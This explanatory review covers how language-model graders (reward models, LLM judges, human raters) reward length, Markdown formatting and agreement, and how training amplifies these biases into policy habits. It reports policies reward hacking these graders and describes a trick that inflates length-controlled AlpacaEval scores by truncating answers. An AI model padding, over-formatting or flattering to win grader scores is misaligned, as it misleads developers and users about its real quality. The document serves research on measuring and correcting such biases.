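# Length, flattery and formatting as recurring exploits of language model graders

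## How are language models' answers graded, and what makes a grader exploitable?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn much about how to respond from grades on their answers. A developer first trains a model on a large amount of text, then has it answer prompts, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make the kinds of answers that scored well more likely. Developers also use such scores to rank finished models. The model that writes the answers is called the *policy*, and any person or other model that scores or compares them is called a *grader*.

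A developer can often check a sum or a piece of code mechanically. Advice, essays and explanations have no answer key, so the grader's score (the *proxy reward*) stands in for quality, and training raises the score whether or not quality improves. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when the score rises while quality stays level or falls. Reward hacking usually exploits a *surface feature*, a measurable trait of an answer that can vary while quality stays the same. Graders have repeatedly favoured answers that are long, heavily formatted, agreeable or confident, and text that resembles their own.

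### Five kinds of grader

The oldest kind of grader is a person comparing two things. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short clips of a learning agent's behaviour and marked one as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text. Hired labelers read a Reddit post and picked the better of two summaries, and the team released nearly 65,000 of these choices. The labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so the judgments that later work builds on are fairly noisy.

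People are too slow to score every answer that a policy writes in training, so Stiennon and colleagues trained a *reward model* to imitate their judgments. It is a language model with an extra output layer that takes a prompt and one answer and produces a single number. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the same method for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and the policy then trained against the reward model on some 31,000 prompts without human labels. Labelers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. In the last stage of training, though, only the reward model scores the policy's answers, and it makes errors in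 imitating human raters.

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades answers by writing out a score or comparison, often with no special training for the job. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, prompted general-purpose models, including GPT-4, to judge answers in place of human raters. The judge reads a question and either picks the better of two answers, with ties allowed, or scores a single answer. It may also get a reference solution. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. But it was weak at grading elementary maths. On ten questions, each judged twice with the two answers in opposite orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of these problems by itself. Telling it to work through the problem first cut the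 failures to 6, and giving it a reference solution cut them to 3.

Later graders extend both remedies by giving the judge more to check against or more room to reason. A *rubric* is a weighted list of criteria, written for a prompt, that a judge checks one by one; the score is the weighted total. *SciLENS* (2026) trained a literature-research agent on a composite reward built from rubrics, and the reward rose to about 80 over some 1,200 steps. The paper presents this rise as confirmation that training worked, but reward hacking would also produce a rising curve, so the curve alone is weak evidence.

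A *reasoning judge* receives the same input as any other LLM judge but writes out its reasoning before it scores. In 2023 this required a special instruction, but later models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini do so by default.

### From a mild preference to a strong habit

Reward models get their numbers from comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents it, every item has a hidden positive strength, and an item's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, this becomes

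P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

which is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Equal rewards give even odds, and a difference of 1 gives about 73%. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The raters' reasons play no part in this. If they picked the longer of two equally good answers somewhat too often, the fitted reward includes a bonus for length.

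The policy then trains to earn reward, with a brake. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by the KL divergence (a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another) and multiplied by a constant, beta. They gave two reasons: the penalty stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model learned. The policy that strikes the best balance has an exact form. For a prompt x and an answer y,

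π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ),

where π₀ is the starting model. Beta is the price of drift. A large beta holds the policy near its start, and a small one lets the reward dominate. (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write beta for the inverse quantity, so a larger value there means stronger optimisation.)

Suppose that two answers are equally good, but the longer one gains 0.4 reward from its length. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, it wins about 60% of comparisons, a preference so mild that a rater might never notice it. Optimising a policy at beta = 0.1 then multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, even though the grader's preference is still mild. If the starting model wrote the two equally often, the optimised policy writes the longer one 98% of the time. If the starting model wrote the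 longer one only once in ten, the optimised policy writes it 86% of the time.

Real training tends to stop short of that optimum. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, edited reward models mid-training and tracked how the policies responded. After 200 steps, the policies had moved between a fifth and a quarter as far as the formula implies. Beta affected where the change levelled off, but not how fast a policy initially changed. So the formula gives the direction of the change and roughly its limit, and raising beta should make little difference early in a run.

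*Best-of-N selection* exploits a grader without any training of the policy. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the grader scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. If the grader gives long answers a bonus, all answers are equally good, and each is equally likely to be long or short, a short answer wins only when all N are short. At N = 8, the probability of that is 1 in 256. The size of the bonus doesn't matter, because selection depends only on the order of the scores.

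*GRPO*, a common reinforcement learning method, also works on groups. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes a step in which the policy writes several answers to each prompt, each answer receives a reward, and the update depends on how each reward compares with the rest of its group. Answers above the group's average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The version that Wang and colleagues tested also divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the spread of rewards in the group, which can make a small bias as influential as a large one. If a group has four long and four short answers, all equally good, a length bonus of 0.04 pushes the policy exactly as hard as a bonus of 0.4.

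### The covariance rule

A single rule connects a grader's leanings to a policy's habits. Let s = 1/β stand for the strength of optimisation. A small increase in s raises the probability of every answer whose reward lies above the policy's current average and lowers the rest, in proportion to the gap. The average of any feature f therefore changes at the rate

d(average of f) / ds = Cov(f, r),

the covariance of the feature with the reward among the policy's own answers to the same prompt. Shapira and colleagues prove a version of this for KL-regularised training and a close analogue for best-of-N, where an answer's rank in the reward order takes the place of the reward.

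In the worked example the covariance is 0.4 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of long answers. It is 0.1 when half the answers are long, and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none are. So training can't amplify a habit that the starting model never shows. Similarly, Shapira and colleagues conclude that if the starting model is sure of its facts, training has little agreement with false beliefs to amplify. They also warn that under strong optimisation a few rare answers with extremely high rewards can dominate, and then the initial covariance no longer determines even the direction of the change.

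The rule applies even when the grader gives no credit for the feature itself. Soubki and colleagues point out that the rule has the same form as the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait spreads when selection acts on something correlated with it. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in which each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and they rewarded only correctness. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. The reward was perfectly accurate, but a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing among four options, so following suggestions was correlated with reward.

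Wang and colleagues tested the rule more stringently. They built eight altered copies of a reward model, each with planted changes in how much it rewarded headings and bold text, list markers, closing summaries and lists of resources, plus an unaltered control. They fixed their forecasts before running 54 training runs from six starting policies. Two of the eight alterations made length go out of control and were excluded under a criterion set in advance. For the other six, the covariance correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes on which its forecast was consistent, and it accounted for 82% of the size of the response. A rival forecast, based on how much an answer's score drops when the feature is deleted, accounted for only 50%. Nearly all of the shortfall was in length, where the rival explained 7% of the response and the covariance explained 84%. None of the planted changes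 targeted length, but answers with more headings also tended to be longer, and the altered reward models gave those longer answers higher scores. These results come from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy and one family of reward models, though the forecast also held under GRPO.

A grader is exploitable when its scores vary with a surface feature, such as length, across the answers that the model being graded writes. This can happen because the grader rewards the feature directly or because the feature correlates with something else it rewards.

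### Why surface features are hard to dismiss

Longer or better organised answers are often better, so a grader that ignores length and formatting can misjudge them. In an early example from Stiennon and colleagues, a policy learned to write longer summaries, and differences in length explained about a third of its advantage over a model that had only imitated human-written summaries. Controlling for length lowered the policy's win rate against the human-written summaries by about 5 points, to about 65%. Labelers also rated the policy's summaries higher on every dimension, especially coverage of the post's important points, so some of the extra length presumably made the summaries better.

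A feature such as length can be both informative and exploitable, and comparisons alone cannot separate the two roles. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many reward functions fit the same set of choices, however many choices the raters make. A reward model that rewards coverage and one that rewards length may agree on nearly every training pair. Their scores diverge once a policy starts writing long answers that cover nothing new, as training encourages it to do. Removing the effect of length altogether risks *overcorrection*, a fix that removes a useful signal along with the bias.

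### How researchers measure a bias

The cleanest way to test whether a grader can be exploited is to have it compare answers that differ in only one feature. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and inserted the rephrased list before the original one. A judge failed if it chose the padded answer over the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each failed 91% of the time, and GPT-4 failed 9% of the time.

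When one feature of an answer can't be edited without changing others, an analyst can use regression to estimate its effect on the score. The analyst collects many graded answers and models the score as a weighted sum of their features and a separate measure of quality, such as correctness or a stronger grader's score. The weight on length then estimates how much the score changes with length when quality is held fixed. This estimate is only as good as the quality measure, because the effect of any merit the measure misses will be attributed to the features correlated with that merit.

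Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, extended controlled pairs into a general framework, CALM, that covers twelve biases. A language model alters an answer or the judge's instructions, for example by lengthening an answer, attaching an invented citation or stating that 90% of people prefer one side. For most of the biases, the main measure is the *robustness rate*, the share of verdicts that stay the same after the change. Because judges are somewhat random, CALM also has them judge the same pair twice with no change and reports the *consistency rate* as a baseline. Across six judges, lengthening an answer left 88% to 98% of verdicts unchanged, against a baseline of 97% or more. A false claim of majority support left only 61% to 79% unchanged, against a baseline of 86% to 93%. Biases had a larger effect on the set of pairs that were closer in quality. This fits the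 worked example above, where nothing else separated the answers, so the bonus for length decided the outcome.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* that CALM counts a verdict as robust if it stays the same after the change, even if it was wrong from the start. They also argue that CALM's "fallacy oversight" should not count as a bias, because a judge that overlooks a flaw in an argument lacks ability and has not been swayed by anything irrelevant. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, uses pairs of answers in which the better one is known, and its score is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. It covers twelve biases in four groups.

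| Group | Biases | What the test changes |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, citations, attractive formatting, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone, specific-looking detail | A model adds the feature to the worse answer and weakens it in the better one |
| Context | Majority opinion, a show of reflection | A line claims majority support for the worse answer, or a "let me think" phrase precedes it |
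| Presentation | Position | The worse answer moves to first place |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better answer opens with a statement of identity |

The two lists of twelve biases overlap only partly. CALM has no test for formatting, sycophancy or assertiveness, and JudgeBiasBench has none for a judge's preference for its own answers.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to these biases. Zhou and colleagues compared two reward models that each picked the better answer about 83% of the time on unaltered pairs. Altering the answers overturned 11% of correct verdicts in one model and 23% in the other. The share of verdicts overturned can overstate bias, however, because any change to the answers will turn some right verdicts wrong. In the model with the 11% figure, 288 verdicts went from right to wrong and 243 went from wrong to right, so much of that 11% may reflect the general effect of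 rewriting an answer. For GPT-3.5 the counts were 1,087 and 118, a gap that is hard to explain except by bias.

All these tests use a fixed set of answers, whereas a policy in training keeps writing new ones and writes more of whatever the grader rewards. Lamparth and colleagues show that this matters for regression because the weight on length depends on the particular collection of answers as well as on the reward model. Subtracting length's contribution brings the weight to zero on that collection by construction, but generally not on the answers that an optimised policy later writes. They prove that the same correction to the same reward model, with identical results on the static test, can raise true quality when training starts from one model and lower it when training starts from another.

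A test under training therefore optimises a policy against the grader, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and then checks the policy's answers with a *reference grader*, a stronger one kept out of training. Wang and colleagues estimate that one reinforcement learning run takes hundreds of GPU-hours. They propose an intermediate step that needs less compute: sample about 16 answers per prompt from the current policy, score them with the old and new reward models, and compute the covariances. Over the first 30 training steps, this method ranked their planted edits almost perfectly by the change in the gap between the proxy reward and two reference graders (a rank correlation of 0.94). By step 200 the correlation had reversed to −0.77, although the order held for three ordinary replacements of the reward model.

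## Do graders still prefer longer answers?

Most graders that researchers tested in 2023 preferred longer answers, and policies trained against them learned to write at length. Researchers have since corrected both leaderboards and reward models for length. Evidence from 2026 shows that some judges still favour padded answers, others have little preference either way, and several recent reward models score long answers lower even when they are correct.

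### Training on length alone

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward that a policy gains in training comes from longer answers alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning method at the time, on three sets of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers (Stack), and machine-generated preferences about dialogue (RLCD). Answers grew longer in every case, with the WebGPT average rising from 100 to 230 tokens (word fragments).

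The team then sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards within each bin. If the policy had learned to write better answers, rewards should have risen among answers of similar length. On WebGPT, gains within bins made up only 2% of the total increase in reward. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit. The 2% figure is unreliable because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same bins. With a stronger penalty on drift, which kept answers to about 120 tokens, the share was still only 15%.

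In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues threw out the reward model and trained the policy on length alone. An answer y earned

R(y) = 1 − | length(y) / L − 1 |,

which peaks when the answer hits a target length L. The only other influence was the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, against 58% for ordinary training. On RLCD the figures were 64% and 63%, and on Stack 59% and 58%. By this measure, the learned reward models were worth little more than a word counter.

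The panel may have liked long answers too, but that can't be the whole explanation. The longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty helped by forcing the policy to reach the target with fuller descriptions rather than repetitive filler, which would have taken it far from its starting model. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT win rate fell to 53% and the RLCD win rate to 51%.

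Raters preferred the longer answer in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, yet the reward model's scores had a 0.72 correlation with length among answers to the same prompt. The team traced this to how the reward model learned. Its predictions were uncertain for most training pairs, and its confident predictions, right or wrong, usually favoured the longer answer, because length was easier to predict from the text than most of what raters wanted.

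The preference for longer answers was hard to remove. Penalising long answers, or leaving them out of training, often stopped the policy from learning at all. Even when these changes worked, answers ended up longer than the starting model's. The team also balanced the data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On WebGPT, this took the correlation between length and reward from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. Balancing did work on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than its starting model (148 tokens against 203) and beat ordinary training in 57% of comparisons. The team guesses that technical answers offer other features that are easy to learn.

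### Correcting a leaderboard

LLM judges had the same weakness. In the padded-list test that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2023, every judge except GPT-4 usually chose the padded answer. The same judges always called a tie when the two answers were identical, so these failures weren't just random.

AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard, soon gave developers a reason to exploit this preference for longer answers. It sends 805 instructions to a model and to a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo also acts as the judge, estimating the probability that the model's answer is better. The model's win rate is the average of these probabilities over all instructions. The designers had randomised the order of the answers but did not correct for length, because human raters showed a similar preference for longer answers.

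Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, tested how much a one-line instruction could change a model's score. The baseline model beat its own ordinary answers 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, and 64.3% of the time when told to answer in as much detail as possible. Some of the gap may be deserved, since a terse answer can leave out something useful. But the request for detail also raised Claude 2.1's score from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the ordinary score of a GPT-4 version that had been level with it.

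Their correction estimates what a model's win rate would have been if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. It starts by fitting a logistic model to the judge's verdicts:

P(m beats b) = logistic( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ).

The first term is the general difference in strength between the model m and the baseline b. In the length term, Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the verdicts on this model depend on length. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long adds little. The last term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, where γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x and the ψs let difficulty affect the two models differently.

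The next step is to set the length term to zero and keep the other fitted values. The formula then gives a new probability for each of the 805 instructions, and their average is the length-controlled win rate. Suppose a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline (a strength difference of −0.5), φ is 1, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer. Ignoring the instruction term, its raw win rate is logistic(−0.5 + 0.76), or about 57%. Without the length term it is logistic(−0.5), or about 38%, so the model appeared to beat the baseline only because its answers were longer.

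After the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged from 41.9% with concise answers to 51.6% with detailed ones, compared with 22.9% to 64.3% before. The new ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The rank correlation over 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though a gain of this size could be due to chance (p = 0.07). One GPT-4 version with short answers climbed 20 places. The models that lost the most were open models that had gone through preference training, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

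The correction can also be exploited with short answers. A cheat can cut a model's answers to a few characters except where they are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributes the bad results to shortness and adds the wins it predicts the model would have had at full length. This trick gave GPT-4's answers a corrected win rate of 25.9%, compared with a raw rate of 3.7%. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards. That lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still three times the raw rate. The method also assumes that answers should be compared at equal length, but for some tasks the user needs the extra length.

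### Separating length from quality in a reward model

The AlpacaEval correction adjusts the score after the judge has given it, and the judge still prefers long answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, tried to remove the preference from the reward model before any policy trains on it. ODIN's final layer produces a quality score and a length score instead of the usual single score, and the model is trained so that their sum predicts which answer the raters chose.

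Two extra terms in the training objective separate the length score from the quality score. One pushes the length score to track the number of tokens and the quality score to be uncorrelated with it. The other keeps the weights that produce the two scores at right angles, so that the scores draw on different features of the answer. The length score can then absorb the part of the raters' choices that length explains. After training the reward model, the developer discards the length score and trains the policy on the quality score alone.

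Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 human comparisons. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on new comparisons dropped only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared answers from trained policies matched for average answer length. They preferred the policies trained with ODIN to those trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty.

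But ODIN still had some preference for length. It agreed with raters 82% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45% of the time, below chance, when they had chosen the shorter one. The ordinary model agreed with them in 39% of those shorter-answer cases. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. These figures imply that ODIN picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%, so ODIN still favoured length more than the raters did. A likely reason is that its training measures correlation over a batch of answers to many different prompts. A reward model's scores can be uncorrelated with length across the batch even if it favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters in training a policy.

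### Have newer judges lost the preference?

The broadest recent test found almost no link between length and verdict. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges from nine providers on the answer pairs in MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. For every judge, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Norman and colleagues infer that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially over two generations of models, and they advise people who validate judges to stop emphasizing it when they use standard pairwise comparisons.

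The correlations Norman and colleagues report don't show a fall over time. The oldest judge in their study, Mixtral 8x22B from April 2024, had a correlation of 0.0084. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had 0.0031, practically the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 (0.0032). Llama 3.3 70B, from December 2024, had 0.0011, below GPT-5.4 from March 2026 (0.0018). The study includes no judge from 2023. Norman and colleagues find a decline only by comparing their correlations with older studies, which measured length effects in other ways.

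A correlation near zero also doesn't rule out a bias, because the test didn't hold quality fixed. If the longer answers in a benchmark are slightly worse on average, a judge's preference for quality can cancel out its preference for length. All the judges also used a single pairwise template. For models with built-in reasoning, the team switched the reasoning off or restricted it where the provider allowed, so the figures are weak evidence of how the same models judge when reasoning at full length. Norman and colleagues acknowledge both limits and write that their result should not be read as a sign that the problem is solved.

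The values are also strangely small. With 2,391 comparisons, chance would typically move the correlation about 0.02 up or down for a judge with no length preference. Judges that see the same pairs will share some of that chance variation, but 21 of them should still differ from one another by more than these do. A simple mistake in the calculation could produce such numbers. If it swapped the verdicts along with the order of the answers but did not swap the lengths, a real preference would cancel out. Nothing shows that this happened, and the team has promised to release every individual verdict, which would settle it. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which presents an analysis tool and tries it on the original MT-Bench verdicts, gives another reason to check. In those verdicts, answer length correlated strongly with win rate for both GPT-4 and the human annotators. A win rate summarises many verdicts,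 so the two results aren't directly comparable, but Norman's judges agreed with the human choices about 80% to 85% of the time when ties are left out, so they should show some of the same pattern.

A more controlled test suggests the opposite for some of the same judges. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, built 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in Norman's study.

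| Judge | Correlation of length and verdict on MT-Bench | Net preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The judges that favoured expanded answers most have the lowest correlations in Norman's data. Both results could be right, because MT-Bench answers often differ in quality, which usually decides the verdict, whereas Soumik's pairs differ in little except length. With only 50 pairs, the scores for GPT-4o and Claude reflect net differences of two and six verdicts, so neither is good evidence of a bias against longer answers. The large positive scores are harder to explain by chance, although some readers might also find an expanded answer more helpful.

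Soumik also tested the judges on 25 pairs in which the shorter answer had been cut off mechanically. All five picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so even the judges that did not favour padding still recognised missing content. One summary line in the paper describes the bias on expanded answers as negative for every judge, which contradicts the paper's own figures. The line is probably left over from an earlier count by position, since the final analysis matches each verdict to the longer answer.

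### Reward models that now penalise length

Reward models give the clearest evidence of a reversal. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *One Bias After Another*. The oldest is a 2023 OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. Three are Skywork-Reward-V2 models, one of which led a standard reward model leaderboard at the time, and the last is from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI).

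The test used grade-school maths problems, where a correct answer can be short or long. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the team kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one, and then with the verbose one. A grader that judges only correctness should do equally well on both comparisons. The table gives the share of correct choices before and after the team's remedy.

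| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa couldn't tell the correct solution from the wrong one when the two were about equally long, and its 84% accuracy when the correct solution was verbose came only from preferring longer answers. The four newer models, by contrast, did worse when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI's model picked the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when it was verbose.

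Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to developers of the newer models overcorrecting when they curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but the study has no version of the same reward model trained without the curation. Alternatively, the small Llama model may have made the solutions worse as it padded them, which would justify a lower score. The remedy's effect counts against this explanation, because the remedy removes information about verbosity but leaves any mistakes in the text.

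The remedy works on the reward model's activations, the long list of numbers that it computes for an answer and converts into a reward at the last step. The team averaged these lists over many verbose correct solutions, did the same for the concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that stands for verbosity. For any new answer with activations h, they removed the part that lies along this direction,

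h′ = h − (p · h) p,

and let the reward model compute its score from h′. This needs no retraining, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether the grader likes or dislikes length, since the step removes the signal whichever way it pushes. In AllenAI's model, accuracy on verbose solutions rose from 56% to 76% with no loss on concise ones. The small gain for Skywork's Llama model was not statistically significant. Average accuracy on a general benchmark, RewardBench 2, went from 70.1% to 69.3%.

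Projecting out one direction doesn't always remove all the information about verbosity. Before the projection, a simple classifier could use the activations of the four newer models to distinguish verbose from concise solutions almost perfectly. Afterwards, its performance fell to nearly chance for AllenAI's model but remained well above chance for the smallest Skywork model.

Fein and colleagues also tried best-of-N selection, with 64 answers per prompt from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On 807 new maths problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length among answers to the same problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of correct selections rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from DeBERTa, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four moved by more than 0.2 points, because their rewards already hardly depended on length among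 these answers. Their penalty showed up on the padded rewrites, which were nearly three times as long as a normal solution.

On 512 everyday prompts from AlpacaEval, a correction using a new direction fitted to prompts of that kind reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.10 to 0.04. Before the correction, four of the five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to longer answers, including all three from Skywork, which had marked down padded maths solutions. Only AllenAI's favoured shorter ones. In length-controlled comparisons, the answers selected after the correction beat those selected before it between 51% and 54% of the time for four models. For AllenAI's, they won only 46% of the time, so the correction made its selections worse. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected reward models, which would exploit any remaining preference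 far more strongly.

The preference for length has therefore weakened in some settings and reversed in others. When two answers differ only in length, recent judges range from strongly preferring the longer one to having no preference. A single reward model can have opposite length preferences in maths and conversation. A standard length penalty would help with a grader like DeBERTa, but it would make AllenAI's model even more likely to choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Such penalties also affect other traits of the answers. Developers need to measure their own grader's length preference on the kind of answers their policy writes before they correct it.

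## Do lists, headings and bold text win points by themselves?

Formatting is a separate exploit from length, and an easier one. A policy has to write extra sentences to make an answer longer, and these may be wrong or obviously repetitive, but it can make the same answer look organised by adding a few symbols. Chatbots write in Markdown, a notation in which a dash starts a list item, hash signs mark a heading and double asterisks make a phrase bold. Adding these symbols doesn't change the content and barely changes the length, so a length correction such as AlpacaEval's can't remove whatever advantage they bring.

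Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured the advantage of formatting by removing a feature from answers that contained it and having graders choose between the two versions. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted a tie as half a win, so 50% means no preference. GPT-4 Turbo preferred bold text 89.5% of the time, emojis 87% and lists 76%. Reward models varied more. ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time but had no preference on lists. FsfairX chose bold text 95.5% of the time and emojis only 15%, so a model trained with it would learn to use bold text and avoid emojis.

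Other researchers had already retrained FsfairX to remove several biases, but not formatting bias. The retrained model, OffsetBias, chose bold text 77.5% of the time, less often than FsfairX did, but it chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

### How little biased data it takes

Zhang and colleagues also deliberately trained reward models to prefer lists or bold text. They took comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public dataset labelled by GPT-4, and deleted every one that contained the feature being tested. A reward model trained on the rest chose lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5%. Then they mixed in a few pairs in which the winning answer had the feature and the losing answer was the same text without it. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data (at most about 500 examples), the reward model chose lists 77.5% of the time and bold text 88%. With 0.14% (at most about 100 examples),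 it chose lists 71.5% of the time.

The added pairs probably had so much influence because the two answers in each pair differed only in formatting, and because the cleaned data contained no formatted answers that lost. Ordinary preference data would contain some, so producing the same bias outside this experiment might take more than 100 examples.

Policies then exploited the biased reward models. The team used DPO, which trains a policy directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Here, the pairs were the policy's own highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The starting model, Llama 3 8B, already used a lot of bold text and lists, and training increased both, even with the reward model built from cleaned data. The team then compared two schedules on a model that used less formatting. One scored all the answers at the start, and the other scored fresh answers from the current policy in each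 of three rounds. The second schedule produced considerably more formatting for the same number of prompts. After one round of 20,000 prompts, it matched the level the first schedule reached with 60,000.

Deleting every formatted answer from the training data removed 57% of the pairs. This nearly eliminated the reward model's preference for bold text and lists, but its accuracy on the harder chat questions in a general benchmark fell from 71% to 64%. Zhang and colleagues got better results by adapting ODIN's two-score design, replacing length with counts of bold words and list items. Many training batches contained no bold text, which made the correlation penalty unstable, so they skipped the penalty for those batches. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on the harder chat questions was 73%. These figures come from fixed pairs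 of answers, not from a policy trained against the corrected reward model.

### Correcting human votes for style

Human voters reward style too, though mostly through length. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control* for Chatbot Arena, which the LMSYS research group then ran. The Arena estimates each model's strength by fitting a Bradley-Terry regression to people's votes. Style control adds four variables to the regression: the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold elements. Each variable has the form

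(A − B) / (A + B),

which LMSYS then rescaled to make the coefficients comparable. Dividing by the sum means that 20 tokens against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. The regression gives each variable a coefficient for its effect on the vote, and each model's strength is then what remains after style has taken its share.

| Variables in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
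|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

An answer that is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival's wins about 56% of votes. An answer of equal length that is one standard deviation ahead on each of lists, headings and bold text wins just under 52%. Leaving length out of the regression raises that figure to about 55%. Heavily formatted answers tend to be long, so most of voters' apparent preference for formatting was a preference for length.

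Small coefficients can still change a ranking in which many models have nearly equal scores. GPT-4o-mini fell from sixth to eighth place when LMSYS controlled for length alone, and to eleventh when it also controlled for formatting. With the same controls, Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to fourteenth, and then to tenth.

Like any such regression, style control can't separate the effect of style from that of quality when the two occur together. LMSYS gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. The formula also can't account for excess when one answer has no headings, because it gives the same value whether the other has one or twenty.

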